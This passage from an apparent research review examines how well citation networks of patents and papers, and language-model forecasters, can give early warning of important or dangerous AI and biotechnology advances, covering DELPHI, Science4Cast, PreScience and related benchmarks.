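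This suggests that a forecaster should prefer citations from the text, and a measure of similarity in wording supports that choice. The median score between a patent and the patents it cites is 0.80 for citations in the text and 0.71 for those on the front page. But there are only about a fifth as many citations in the text, and Verluise and colleagues did not test whether these citations improve forecasts.

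Citation practice has also changed. In *Patent citations reexamined*, Kuhn, Younge and Marco (2020) compared the text of every US patent with every other and found that patents have become much less similar to the ones they cite. In recent years, patents with more than 100 references made up less than 5 per cent of all patents but contained 46.8 per cent of all references. Examiners told the researchers that they can hardly review so many in the time available. After repeating several well-known studies, the researchers concluded that outdated assumptions about citations had misled the field.

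This could be a particular problem for centrality, because a patent with 300 references adds 300 arrows to the network, and each arrow can connect many earlier patents to many later ones. Comparing the network with randomised versions may remove some of this effect. However, the equation assumes that a given centrality means the same thing across decades, which is harder to defend if the meaning of a citation has changed.

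### Noise in a field and noise in a single link

Economists reasonably reply that even if individual citations are unreliable, random errors largely cancel out over a whole field. Suppose patents in one field make 10,000 citations to other fields, and half of them are meaningless. If the meaningless ones are spread at random, the field will still cite the fields it really depends on more than the others. The successful forecasts of patent volume support this reply, since a map of pure noise could not have produced them.

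A larger sample averages out citation errors only if they are random. Alcácer and Gittelman found that examiners were more likely than inventors to cite recent patents and patents in the same technical class, so a larger sample would repeat this bias. The published version of their study, *Patent citations as a measure of knowledge flows*, warns that combining examiner and inventor citations can bias conclusions about what inventors knew and make results look more certain than they are. The problem may be worse for AI than for most technologies, because *Applicant and examiner citations in U.S. patents* (Alcácer, Gittelman and Sampat, 2009) found that examiners add a larger share of citations in electronics, communications and computing.

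Averaging over many citations doesn't help with a claim about one advance. A forecaster who wants to trace an unaided break-in to a particular method several steps upstream needs every citation in the chain to record a real influence. If half of all citations are meaningless, and their errors are independent, a chain of three has only a one-in-eight chance of being real throughout.

Even when an earlier invention influenced a later one, it may not have been necessary. As Alcácer and Gittelman point out, a citation can mean that the later invention would have been impossible without the earlier one, or merely that both belong to the same kind of technology. The patent record doesn't show which. An expert could read the patents in a short chain and judge which steps were necessary, but someone would first have to select that chain from millions.

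Citations are also slow to identify important patents. *Early identification of important patents through network centrality* (Mariani, Medo and Lafond, 2018) tested a measure that gives more weight to citations from important patents and corrects for a patent's age. This measure identified significant patents earlier than a simple citation count did. But patents gather citations much more slowly than scientific papers do, so important patents are harder to spot early than important papers.

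### Machine learning in the patent record

Much of machine learning never enters a patent network, because researchers often publish a method and release the code without patenting it. In *Technology Trends 2019*, the World Intellectual Property Organization counted nearly 340,000 AI inventions with patent applications since the 1950s and more than 1.6 million scientific papers on AI, or almost five papers for each invention. This ratio suggests that a network built only from patents would leave out a great deal. It does not give the share of important advances that companies patented, because a paper may contain no new method and a patent may cover a minor one.

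Front-page citation data also omit some inventions that people tried to patent. Verluise and colleagues note that applicants withdraw or abandon close to half of all applications, and front-page citations are available only for granted patents. An abandoned application may still describe an advance that others later use.

Patent data also arrive late. Since November 2000, the US patent office has normally published applications 18 months after the first filing, and outsiders usually cannot read them before then. The citations that connect an application to later work take even longer to appear. An 18-month delay matters little for a slow-moving technology such as milling machines, but at Epoch AI's rate, the cost of a given level of AI performance would fall nearly 50-fold in that time.

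The transformer, the neural-network design behind today's large language models, shows how much this delay can matter. Google first applied for a patent on it in May 2017, and its researchers released their paper the following month. The patent office published the application in November 2018 and granted the patent in October 2019. A forecaster who read papers could therefore have known about the transformer 17 months before one who read only patents. By the time the application was published, OpenAI had already built its first GPT model on the design, and Google had built BERT, another influential language model.

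## Early warning of important biotechnology papers

Papers appear sooner than patents and gather citations faster, so important papers should be easier to recognise early. Weis and Jacobson (2021), in *Learning on knowledge graph dynamics provides an early warning of impactful research*, tested this in biotechnology with a system called DELPHI (Dynamic Early-warning by Learning to Predict High Impact). In a retrospective test, it identified 19 of 20 landmark biotechnologies. But DELPHI predicts how much attention a paper will get from other scientists, which is very different from predicting danger.

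### The graph and the features

DELPHI uses a graph of papers, authors, institutions and journals, with links for relationships such as who wrote a paper and which papers cite it. Weis and Jacobson took their data from 42 journals between 1980 and 2019, including *Nature*, *Cell* and *The Lancet*, and the graph has 7.8 million nodes and 201 million links. Only the citation links resemble the arrows of a dependency network, since the others describe the people and organisations around the research.

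From this graph the researchers calculated features, the quantities that the model receives about each paper. Jiang, Raza and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of medical technologies may be predicted using constructed graph bibliometrics*, later applied the method to medical papers and listed 28 of them. They are roughly of four kinds:

| What the features describe | Examples |
|---|---|
| How scientists have received the paper | Citations in the current year; number of different authors citing it |
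| The author's record | Total citations; years since first paper; h-index (20 if the author has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each) |
| The journals the author publishes in | Average citations per paper; change in that average over two years |
| Position in the network | Centrality of the paper; centrality of the author among co-authors |

The model learns which combinations of features tended to come before high impact, and none of these features comes from the paper's text. On *Scaling Science*, the MIT Media Lab's web page about the project, Weis and Jacobson explain in response to critics that DELPHI looks for patterns in how the scientific community reacts to new research. Some scientists must therefore notice a paper before DELPHI can give a warning based on more than the author's reputation.

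Weis and Jacobson define a high-impact paper as one in the top 5 per cent for centrality five years after publication. They measure centrality with a version of PageRank, which is also used to rank web pages. A paper's PageRank is the share of time a reader would spend on it if they started at a random paper, kept following random references, and occasionally jumped to a new random paper. A citation therefore counts for more when it comes from a paper that is itself widely cited. Like the patent centrality scores, the measure compares each paper with others of about the same age. The top 5 per cent account for 35 per cent of all the impact in the graph, according to MIT News' *Using machine learning to predict high-impact research*.

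### How well DELPHI predicted impact

Jiang and colleagues report that DELPHI had a balanced accuracy of 0.77 with one year of data after publication and 0.87 with two years. Balanced accuracy, which is 0.5 for random guessing, is the average of the share of high-impact papers that the system flags and the share of other papers that it does not flag.

A funder can't work out from this score how many false alarms to expect. Among 10,000 papers, 500 are in the top 5 per cent. If DELPHI flagged 87 per cent of those and left 87 per cent of the rest unflagged, it would produce 435 hits and 1,235 false alarms. If those rates were 75 and 99 per cent instead, the balanced accuracy would still be 0.87, but DELPHI would produce 375 hits and 95 false alarms.

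The real figures may be closer to the 75 and 99 per cent case, in which about 20 per cent of the flags are wrong. Times Higher Education's *Artificial intelligence tool predicts ‘seminal’ research* (2021) reports that choosing papers by their citations after two years would produce about 40 per cent false positives, and that DELPHI halved this rate. According to MIT News, DELPHI also found more than twice as many high-impact papers as citation counts alone. It identified 60 per cent of the "hidden gems", papers that a citation threshold would have missed. This is a clear improvement for a funder who wants to know which papers other scientists will build on.

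The blinded look-back covered 20 landmark biotechnologies from 1980 to 2014, and in some cases the warning came within a year of publication. But with so few cases, the true hit rate could plausibly be as low as 75 per cent. Experts also chose the landmarks knowing that they had succeeded, so most had probably become central in the literature, the outcome that DELPHI predicts.

A list of successes can't show how many other papers DELPHI would have flagged. The system analysed almost 1.7 million papers, and the top 5 per cent of those is about 85,000, far too many for a government to read.

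Weis and Jacobson also made predictions about the future, which removes the problem of hindsight. They trained a model on data from 2017 and earlier, gave it data from 2018 and 2019 on papers published in 2018, and released a list of about 50 papers it ranked highly. The list included papers on a DNA nanorobot for treating cancer, new versions of the gene-editing enzyme Cas9, and a neural network that plans how to make chemicals.

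The five years ended in 2023, but citation totals alone can't show whether the predictions came true, because DELPHI predicted each paper's centrality relative to other papers of the same age. Many of the picks were also fairly safe, since about two-thirds of the listed papers already had at least 100 citations by 2019, and one, on combining data from single cells, had 1,040. Two papers with only 24 citations each, one on influenza and one on autoimmune disease, are a better test of whether DELPHI can find neglected work.

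The list also shows that a paper can have impact without enabling a new capability. It includes a statistical study of deaths in 195 countries and a comparison of health spending in rich countries. Both may be very useful, but neither is an advance that a later technology would need.

### Criticism and replies

Researchers soon objected on Twitter, and Horizons' *Algorithms predict the success of publications* collected some of their comments. Anders Sandberg of the University of Oxford quoted the rule that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. If funders paid for high scores, for example, scientists could arrange to cite one another. Daniel Koch of King's College London said that the system defines impact mostly by citations, so it rewards science for referring to itself. Andreas Bender, who directs an innovation campus in Berlin, expected the system to carry existing academic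 biases into the future.

Weis and Jacobson reply that combining many features should make scores harder to manipulate than simple citation counts, but they want more studies of this. They also say that users can substitute their own definition of impact, and that DELPHI should help experts find overlooked papers, not replace their judgement. They respond to the concern about bias by arguing that the system finds good work that citation counts miss.

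Still, they concede that before a paper has any citations, the only available features concern reputation, such as its author and journal. Bender's objection therefore applies most strongly to the earliest warnings. Jiang and colleagues' results also support the objection. In their model for newly published papers, centrality was the most important feature, but the next four all described the author's record and together mattered almost as much.

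Another difficulty is that the model predicts future centrality from features that include present centrality. Jiang and colleagues reply that a child's future height also depends on more than present height. This is fair for a forecast several years ahead. But when they gave a model five years of data to predict impact at five years, it scored almost perfectly because its inputs included the answer.

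Jiang and colleagues' other scores, all above 0.95, look much better than DELPHI's but are probably inflated. Few papers are high-impact, so they created artificial examples by blending real ones. They did this before splitting the data into training and test sets, so a test paper could be a close copy of papers in the training set.

In *MIRAI*, Li and Jacobson (2026) list DELPHI's need for data from after publication as a limitation and present a successor that uses only a paper's title, abstract and date.

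### Papers that nobody cites for years

Some important papers go unnoticed for years and then suddenly attract many citations. Researchers call such papers Sleeping Beauties. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) measured how common they are among 22 million papers.

They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its year of publication to its citations in its best year, then measured how far the real count fell below the line in each year. Their "beauty coefficient" is

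B = Σₜ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

where cₜ is the number of citations in year t after publication and ℓₜ is the height of the line in that year. The sum runs from publication to the best year. Dividing by cₜ means that even a few early citations lower the score considerably, as these invented papers show:

| Citations in years 0 to 5 | B |
|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 2, 2, 2, 10 | 6 |
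| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 20 |

A paper's awakening year is the year when its citations are farthest from the line. For the last paper in the table, this is year 4, just before its citations jump.

Ke and colleagues found no natural boundary between Sleeping Beauties and ordinary papers. About 1 per cent of the papers, or more than 220,000, have a coefficient above 33. A paper that nobody cites for ten years and that then gets eight citations in one year would score 36, so a paper can score this high without being famous. At the extreme, some papers went largely unnoticed for more than half a century before becoming highly influential.

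One of these papers, published by the statistician Karl Pearson in 1901, is on principal component analysis, a technique for reducing many measurements to a few that keep most of the information. Machine-learning researchers now use it routinely. The paper has the sixth-highest coefficient in the collection, and its burst of citations began in 2002. A forecaster counting citations would have had little reason to select it at any time in the twentieth century. But people may have used the technique without citing Pearson, so the late citations don't prove that the technique went unused.

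Delayed recognition often begins when researchers in another field find a use for a paper. In about 80 per cent of the 1,000 most extreme cases, at least three-quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. For instance, a 1977 study of a small social network went almost unnoticed for about 30 years. Then Girvan and Newman used its data to test their method for finding communities in networks, and other network scientists began using the study too.

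Papers that go largely uncited for years before attracting attention are a serious problem for any system that watches early citations. The usual citation models also miss these papers, because the models imply that a paper succeeds early or never. Counting citations from only a few journals makes them even harder to detect. Ke and colleagues found that three physics papers among their 15 most extreme cases did not rank near the top when they counted only citations from the American Physical Society's own journals. Limiting DELPHI to 42 journals could hide a late awakening in the same way.

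Inventors and scientists can also notice a paper at different times. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) found a correlation of only 0.09 between delayed recognition in patents and delayed recognition in other papers. A forecaster who watched only scientific citations could miss a paper that inventors had just begun to use.

Watching every neglected paper would also be impractical. According to *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015), the chance that a deeply neglected paper will become widely cited falls rapidly the longer it is neglected. Most such papers will never matter, and their citation records don't show which ones will.

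### Forecasting the growth of research areas

Other forecasters predict the growth of whole research areas, so one neglected paper matters less. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, predicts growth for clusters of papers like those Probasco and Schoeberl used. The *Documentation* of CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) describes nearly 92,000 clusters, which group papers by citations and similar wording.

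CSET predicts which clusters will grow extremely fast over the next three years. According to ETO's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science*, fewer than 9 per cent of clusters belong to this group. The researchers developed their model on forecasts for 2015 to 2022, training it on 80 per cent of the clusters and testing it on the rest. This split is a weaker test than a backtest, because the model can learn from the training clusters what happened in the years it is tested on.

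ETO acknowledges that the clusters come from a single snapshot of the literature and do not record how research areas split or merged. A test on past years therefore probably uses some information that was not available at the time, as patent studies do when they use a recent list of classes.

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, had earlier supported similar work. According to its *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE) Program*, experts took a great deal of time to find new technical capabilities, and their conclusions were rarely checked systematically. FUSE set accuracy benchmarks for forecasts made from scientific literature. Researchers later used hundreds of thousands of forecasts to test a method that predicts exceptional growth three years ahead. The method beat the benchmarks in six of nine major fields of science and met them in 10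 of 11 disciplines within computing.

This is encouraging evidence that research growth is predictable, including in computing. A funder could use such forecasts to decide where to send experts, who would still have to judge whether the growth meant new capabilities. IARPA's later ForeST program built on FUSE and added the judgement of many experts, partly through a public forecasting tournament.

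### How many warnings would be false

Suppose a government screens 10,000 new papers, 10 of which matter for a dangerous capability. Its screen catches 90 per cent of those 10 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. The government will receive 9 true warnings and about 500 false ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of the flagged papers will matter.

The false alarms outnumber the correct warnings because harmless papers are so much more common. For half the warnings to be correct, the screen could wrongly flag only 9 of the 9,990 harmless papers, or about 0.09 per cent. DELPHI's task is easier because 5 per cent of papers are high-impact by definition, compared with the 0.1 per cent that matter in this example.

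A screen might do better if researchers trained it on a specific outcome. The US National Institutes of Health built a system to predict whether a later clinical trial or guideline would cite a paper. With as little as two years of data, it was right 84 per cent of the time, according to ACT-IAC. But its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of relevant papers found, was 0.56. If those two shares were equal, each would be 56 per cent. Training a similar system to predict dangerous capabilities would be harder, because far fewer papers have led to a known dangerous capability than have been cited by clinical trials.

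Even so, the imaginary screen would save a great deal of work. Before screening, 1 paper in 1,000 matters. Among the flagged papers, it is about 1 in 57. If an expert needs an hour for each paper, reading all 10,000 would take about five working years, and reading the flagged ones would take about three months. Suppose the expert also catches 90 per cent of the papers that matter and wrongly keeps 5 per cent of the others:

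| Stage | Papers that matter | Other papers |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 10 | 9,990 |
| After the screen | 9 | about 500 |
| After expert review | about 8 | about 25 |

Roughly one in four of the remaining papers now matters, assuming that the expert and the screen make unrelated mistakes. That may be too optimistic, since a famous author or a prestigious journal could bias both. The 90 per cent figure is also generous, because nobody has shown that the papers that matter for danger resemble the high-impact papers that DELPHI finds.

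The government could reasonably use the first list to decide what its experts read, and the second to choose which defensive research to fund, since a mistaken grant may still produce something useful. Restricting papers based on the screen alone would be much harder to justify, because the government would hold back about 55 unimportant papers for every important one.

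## Forecasts of AI research from its own literature

Machine-learning researchers have also tried to forecast their own field from its papers. Most of their forecasts concern which subjects people will study together, which papers they will cite and which topics will grow. A few recent tests come closer to a worried funder's question of whether a piece of research will make systems perform better.

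### Predicting which concepts researchers will combine

The 2021 Science4Cast competition was an early attempt to forecast AI research from its own literature. In *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022) describe the competition and extend its results. They took the titles and abstracts of 143,000 AI papers from 1992 to 2020 and extracted 64,719 concepts, such as "decision tree" and "support vector machine". They linked two concepts whenever a title or abstract contained both, which produced nearly 18 million links.

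The task was link prediction, or forecasting which unconnected points of a network will later be linked. Each method received the network as it stood one, three or five years before 2021 and 10 million unlinked pairs of concepts, then ranked the pairs by how likely they were to appear together in a paper by 2021.

The researchers scored each ranking by its AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that it places a randomly chosen pair that gained a link above a randomly chosen pair that did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The best methods reached 0.93, and more than 0.99 when the task was to find pairs that would appear together in at least three papers.

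These methods used features that people had chosen, such as how many links each concept had, how fast that number was growing, and how many neighbours the two concepts shared. They beat end-to-end learning, in which a program works out for itself what to look for in the raw network. Krenn and colleagues found this surprising and did not settle on an explanation. A likely explanation is that the network grows in a simple pattern, in which popular concepts keep gaining links. Adding up the two concepts' existing links, with no learning, predicted new links better than some of the learning methods did. An end-to-end program has to learn this pattern from few examples, because only about 1 to 3 per cent of the pairs gained a link.

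The same pattern makes the high scores less impressive. The ten most connected concepts include "real world", "large scale" and "experimental result", and a forecast that a new method will appear in the same abstract as "experimental result" is not useful. Like the links based on patent wording, these links have no direction. Krenn and colleagues point out that a predicted link does not show how important the combination will be.

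In the invented network that ended in an unaided break-in, link prediction might have paired long inputs with computer code in year 2, a year before the whole-project reader appeared. But it would probably have ranked the pairing of long inputs with legal contracts just as highly, and neither link would have suggested a break-in.

### Predicting which combinations people will cite

In *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) tried to predict which new pairs of concepts would attract many citations. Their 37,960 concepts come from optics and quantum physics, not AI, but the method builds directly on Science4Cast. They drew links between concepts from 21 million papers and recorded for each link the citations of the papers that created it.

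The neural network's training data were pairs of concepts that had no link in 2016, labelled with what had happened to them by 2019. Its test data were pairs that had no link in 2019, with outcomes up to 2022. This is a proper backtest, except that the list of concepts includes some hindsight because it came from papers published as late as February 2023.

The network's AUC was 0.948 for predicting which pairs would collect at least 100 citations within three years. However, most of the pairs that fell short were ones nobody would study at all. Gu and Krenn therefore ran a harder test using only pairs that did gain a link, and the AUC for separating those with at least 100 citations from those with five or fewer was about 0.67. Much of the network's performance on the first test therefore came from predicting whether anyone would study a pair at all.

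As with DELPHI, a high score can accompany many false alarms. For a lower threshold of 10 citations, Gu and Krenn report a setting that identifies 83 per cent of the successful pairs and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. The 10 million test pairs averaged 0.029 citations each, or about 290,000 in total, so at most 29,000 pairs can have reached 10 citations. The network would flag at most 24,000 successful pairs, along with nearly a million unsuccessful ones.

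A funder could avoid most of these by reading only the top of the list, where pairs later received more than 1,000 times the average number of citations. But when Gu and Krenn ranked all the pairs still unlinked in January 2023, "renewable energy" and "cancer cell" came first, which they call a very high-risk bet. The popularity of the two subjects probably explains the ranking better than any scientific connection between them.

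### PreScience and its seven tasks

In *PRESCIENCE*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) built a much broader test from 98,000 AI papers. They let methods learn from papers that appeared between October 2023 and September 2024, then tested the methods on papers from the following twelve months. Author records and citation counts stop at each paper's publication date, so methods can't use, for example, the fact that an author later became famous.

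For each paper, the data include its "influential references", the few earlier works that seem most central to it, about three on average. Using only these references excludes many of the courtesy citations that weaken other maps, but an influential reference may still not have been necessary for the paper.

| Task | What the method receives | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a paper's other authors | The first author | nDCG 0.49 |
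| Choose the prior work a team will build on | The team | nDCG 0.15 |
| Write the paper's title and abstract | Its influential references | 5.9 out of 10 for similarity |
| Predict citations in the first 12 months | The whole paper record | Rank correlation 0.53 |
| Predict which earlier papers later work will combine with a new paper | The new paper | nDCG 0.38 |
| Predict the change in each topic's share of papers | Earlier papers | R-squared 0.17 |
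| Predict the change in share for each pair of topics | Earlier papers | R-squared 0.19 |

Three of the tasks use nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which scores a ranked list. In its basic form, each correct item at position *r* adds 1/log₂(*r* + 1) to the list's total, which is then divided by the total for a perfect list. If only one paper is correct, a method scores 1 for ranking it first, 0.5 for ranking it third, and about 0.15 for ranking it 100th.

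The best score for choosing prior work was also 0.15. The comparison with 100th place is only rough, because most papers have more than one correct answer and an average can combine a few good lists with many bad ones. But when the best method listed as many papers as a team had built on, only 6 per cent of the listed papers were correct. Ranking papers by how often the team had cited them before scored 0.10, so teams returning to familiar work accounted for much of the modest success. The method also used the identity of the team that would write the paper, which a real forecaster would not know.

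Predicting which papers will be combined is closer to predicting what a new advance will unlock. For each new paper, the task was to rank earlier papers by how often later work would build on both within about eight months. Such predictions would be useful for a capability like the unaided break-in, which needed both a whole-project reader and a command-running agent. The best score, 0.38, came from a program that spent up to 12 hours designing and testing its own ranking strategies. The best simple method, which chose papers similar to the new paper's references, scored 0.30. That method is likely to favour combinations within one line of research over unexpected ones. Eight months is also not long to prepare a defence.

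A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the method ranked all the papers correctly by citations, and 0 would mean no relationship between the predicted and actual rankings. A score of 0.53 is useful for sorting papers, but the predictions missed by an average of 4.3 citations, when the average paper received 5.8. A twelve-month count also misses recognition that comes later. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) argue more generally that citations reflect the visibility of authors and laboratories more than the quality of the research.

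In the writing task, a score of 1 means the generated abstract is only on a related subject, and 10 means it is nearly a paraphrase of the real one. GPT-5, with tools for searching earlier papers, averaged 5.9. Copying a randomly chosen influential reference unchanged would have scored 4.3.

Some individual results were much better. One paper from September 2025 showed that a language model's internal activity contains a direction that marks questions it can't answer. GPT-5 proposed almost the same idea and scored 9, but it had received the paper's influential references, including one on how language models internally represent true and false statements. A forecaster would first have had to pick those references out of hundreds of thousands of papers, and the best score on that task was 0.15.

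### Why a forecast can rank topics well and still be badly wrong

Ajith and colleagues sorted papers into 202 topics and predicted how each topic's share of all papers would change from one year to the next. R-squared compares a forecast's squared errors with those from a baseline that assigns every topic the true average change. It is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one as accurate as that baseline, and negative for one that is worse.

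One method, citation momentum, had a correlation of 0.61 with the real changes, the highest of any method for single topics, but an R-squared of −2.37. An invented example with three topics shows how this can happen:

| Topic | Real change in share (percentage points) | Forecast change |
|---|---|---|
| Code-writing agents | +1 | +3 |
| Machine translation | 0 | 0 |
| Image editing | −1 | −3 |

The correlation is 1 because each forecast is exactly three times the real change. The forecast errors are 2, 0 and −2, and their squares sum to 8. Predicting no change for any topic would give squared errors that sum to 2, so R-squared is 1 − 8/2 = −3.

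Citation momentum probably failed in a similar way. It adds up the citations to a topic's papers, then converts the total into an expected number of papers, using the same conversion rate for every topic. If that rate doesn't hold the following year, the forecasts can be far too large or too small even when their order is roughly right. An R-squared of −2.37 means the squared errors were 3.37 times as large as those from always predicting the average. A funder could still use the method to choose ten topics to examine, but not to estimate how much any of them will grow.

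The best R-squared for single topics, 0.17, came from a method based on the past records of each topic's authors. Linear extrapolation of past trends scored 0.15 for single topics and 0.19 for pairs. NSF wanted forecasting models to beat this kind of extrapolation, but here the best one did so by only 0.02 for single topics, and none did for pairs. Ajith and colleagues tried only simple methods on these two tasks, so there may be room for improvement.

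Even a perfect trend forecast would describe research activity rather than capability. The list of topics includes code-generation agents but has no topic for cyberattacks or biological weapons. About 6 per cent of papers fitted none of the topics, and the researchers left them out of the trend tests, although a new line of work could well start among them.

### A simulated year of AI research

Ajith and colleagues also combined several of their methods to simulate the AI literature from October 2024 onwards. For each day, the simulation drew the number of new papers, put together teams of authors and selected earlier work for them to build on. GPT-5 then wrote the titles and abstracts. Later simulated papers could build on these new ones. The researchers ran the simulated year six times and compared the results with what scientists published.

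The simulated papers were less diverse than the real ones, and they became less novel as the year went on. This decline largely disappeared when the researchers compared the papers only with the literature from before the simulation, so the simulated papers were becoming more like one another rather than returning to old research. The simulated teams and their reading were more varied than the real ones, which suggests that the narrowing came mainly from GPT-5's writing.

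This is a serious problem for simulating the path to a dangerous capability. Breakthroughs are by definition unusual, so a simulation that keeps producing typical papers will tend to omit them, along with everything that would have built on them. A simulation without the long-input method, for example, would probably never reach the whole-project reader.

Using a newer language model, or instructing the model to take more risks, might make the simulated papers more varied, but the simulation could generate many strange ideas and still miss the one that worked.

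### Language models as forecasters

Other researchers ask language models directly what will happen next, without using a network. *ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 500 tasks in four areas of AI. The tasks include choosing which research direction would gain momentum or which obstacle was holding a field back. The models could read only papers from before a cutoff date in late 2025, and the researchers scored the models' answers against later papers.

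Tian and colleagues compared language models alone with research agents, which search the papers and reason through them in several steps. With GPT-5.2, the agents raised the score for persuasiveness from 0.69 to about 0.74, but the score for matching later developments rose only from 0.62 to about 0.64. The agents also supported their conclusions with better evidence than a simple search system did. One agent scored 0.89 for the evidence behind its plan but 0.20 for matching later developments. It had ranked a research direction last because the tools were immature, but improving those tools turned out to be the top priority.

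The researchers call this pseudo-foresight, and it could easily mislead a government official who judges a forecast by how well it reads. Adding checks between gathering evidence and reaching a decision raised the match with later developments by only 0.03. ForeSci is easier than real forecasting because Tian and colleagues deliberately chose developments that a reader could have inferred from earlier papers, so it provides little evidence about how well surprises can be forecast.

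Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, had models forecast research on 52 topics. For each topic, a model read recent papers and proposed five ideas, and another model checked whether papers from the next few months matched them. The best model had at least one match 95 per cent of the time. But about 41 per cent of the broadest forecasts matched a later paper, compared with 21 per cent of the most specific. A prediction that somebody will make AI agents more reliable is almost certain to come true, but it doesn't help in choosing what to fund.

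*Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) presents a way to measure how specific a model's foresight is. The model tries to work out the central idea of a paper it has never seen by generating multiple-choice questions and assigning a probability to each possible answer. A second model with access to the paper's idea then picks the right answer. If the first model gave that answer a probability of *p*, the hint provides −log₂ *p* bits of information. That is 1 bit for a probability of 50 per cent and about 10 bits for one in a thousand.

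On 87 prominent AI papers from May to September 2026, the best single model, Claude Fable 5.1, needed a median of 69.9 bits of hints. For the papers it solved, another model, Claude Opus 5, used about 12 of its 72 bits to find the research field and about 44 to find key terms, which were often concepts outside its first guesses. Most of the bits therefore went to finding what made a paper different from others in its field, which a funder needs to know to single out one advance.

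A figure of 69.9 bits guarantees only that the model has at least about a one-in-10²¹ chance of producing the idea without help. Wen and colleagues warn that this does not mean models lack good ideas, because the figure applies to one particular idea and the model might produce many other good ones. That is less reassuring for someone who needs warning of a particular advance than for someone who wants an AI system to do useful research.

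### Forecasting results instead of attention

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, came closer to forecasting capabilities. They collected 4,760 scientific events, 1,141 of them in AI, including new records on AI capability tests. They focused on events after each model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data end.

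GPT-5.4 chose the right technical approach from four options 79 per cent of the time. But none of the six models was right more than 53 per cent of the time about whether an advance would happen by a certain date, and guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The models also tended to predict dates that were too late, by a median of between four months and more than two years. For example, the best score on OSWorld-Verified, which tests whether AI systems can operate a computer, was 79.6 per cent in April 2026. It passed 83 per cent the next month, earlier than any of the models had predicted.

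People seem to forecast AI advances better than language models do. Given the same background material on 100 AI events, participants correctly judged whether an advance would happen 73 per cent of the time, compared with 52.5 per cent for GPT-4o. However, GPT-4o is now an old model, and the participants answered after many of the events had happened. The researchers told them to skip any events they recognised, but some may have remembered outcomes without realising it.

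Forecasts of individual experiments are more successful. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked models how much 269 proposed changes to machine-learning programs would improve or worsen the programs' scores. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82 per cent of the time and had an R-squared of 0.49. All the models underestimated large changes, and the best predicted about 60 per cent of their actual size. Some of this underestimation is reasonable caution. If a forecaster knows that one of ten ideas will be a great success but not which, the best estimate for each is a moderate gain, so even a reasonable forecast will understate a breakthrough.

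Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, improved this kind of forecast by giving a model records of earlier experiments. In five research settings, the average rank correlation between predicted and real gains rose from 0.51 to 0.77. In a separate test, records from other settings raised the correlation less, from 0.63 to 0.73. In a further test on one small language model, adding records helped more than switching to a better forecasting model or letting the forecaster reason for longer.

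These forecasts predict performance, but only for a specific change that someone has already proposed, using a score that researchers already measure. They could help a laboratory choose next week's experiments, but could not tell a government which new ability will appear in three years. They also depend on data that the published literature mostly lacks. Wang and colleagues used 2,653 experiments that took more than 170,000 hours of computing on advanced chips, and papers usually leave out most failed experiments. AI companies have many records of such experiments, so they may be able to forecast their own progress considerably better than a government that has only their papers.

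## Prerequisite graphs built by language models

To find out which research a dangerous capability would depend on, a government has to trace a dependency network backwards from that capability. This works only if each link shows that one piece of work needed another. PreScience came closer to this than earlier maps by keeping only the few references that seemed most central to each paper, but it still linked whole papers. In 2026, three projects tried to record which specific advances depended on which others. Two used language models to read more than half a million papers each, and the third asked experts what a piece of research could not have been done without.

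### What a citation can mean

*Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field* (Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) sorted 1,969 citations from papers on language processing into seven functions. It also recorded whether each citation was essential to understanding the citing paper's contribution or only showed where that paper stood among other work.

| Function | What the citing paper does | Citations | Share essential |
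|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Gives relevant information about the field | 1,021 | 0% |
| Use | Uses the earlier work's data or methods | 365 | 98% |
| Comparison | Points out similarities or differences | 344 | 23% |
| Motivation | Shows a need for certain data, goals or methods | 98 | 7% |
| Future work | Mentions something its authors may try later | 68 | 0% |
| Continuation | Takes its authors' own earlier work further | 51 | 90% |
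| Extension | Extends the earlier work's data or methods | 22 | 95% |

About 26 per cent of the citations were essential, but that share depends on the sample, because the researchers added examples of three rare functions. A citation can also be essential to understanding a paper even if the paper doesn't build on the cited work, as when the point of the paper is that it beats an older method.

In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how often papers that cite a foundation model use it. Foundation models are large systems, such as GPT-4, that other people can adapt to many tasks. The researchers collected 1.4 million mentions of 1,629 models from about 522,000 papers, and separated papers that used or customised a model from papers that only discussed one. Over five years, counting citations overestimated real adoption by 160 per cent,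 which means that only about 38 per cent of the papers that cited a model used it. The method misses some real use, for example when a paper cites a model once in general terms and later uses it without citing it again.

Scientists also report that many of their references had little influence on their work. In a survey described in *Status drives how we cite* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2020), 9,380 authors rated how much 17,154 references had influenced their papers. They rated 54 per cent of the references "minor" or "very minor", the two lowest ratings, where "very minor" meant that the paper would have been very similar without the reference. The chance that a reference had a major influence rose from about 6 per cent for cited papers with one citation to 21 per cent for those with 10,000. This is a problem for early warning, because a forecaster needs to find an advance before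 it is famous, when a citation to it is least likely to reflect real dependence.

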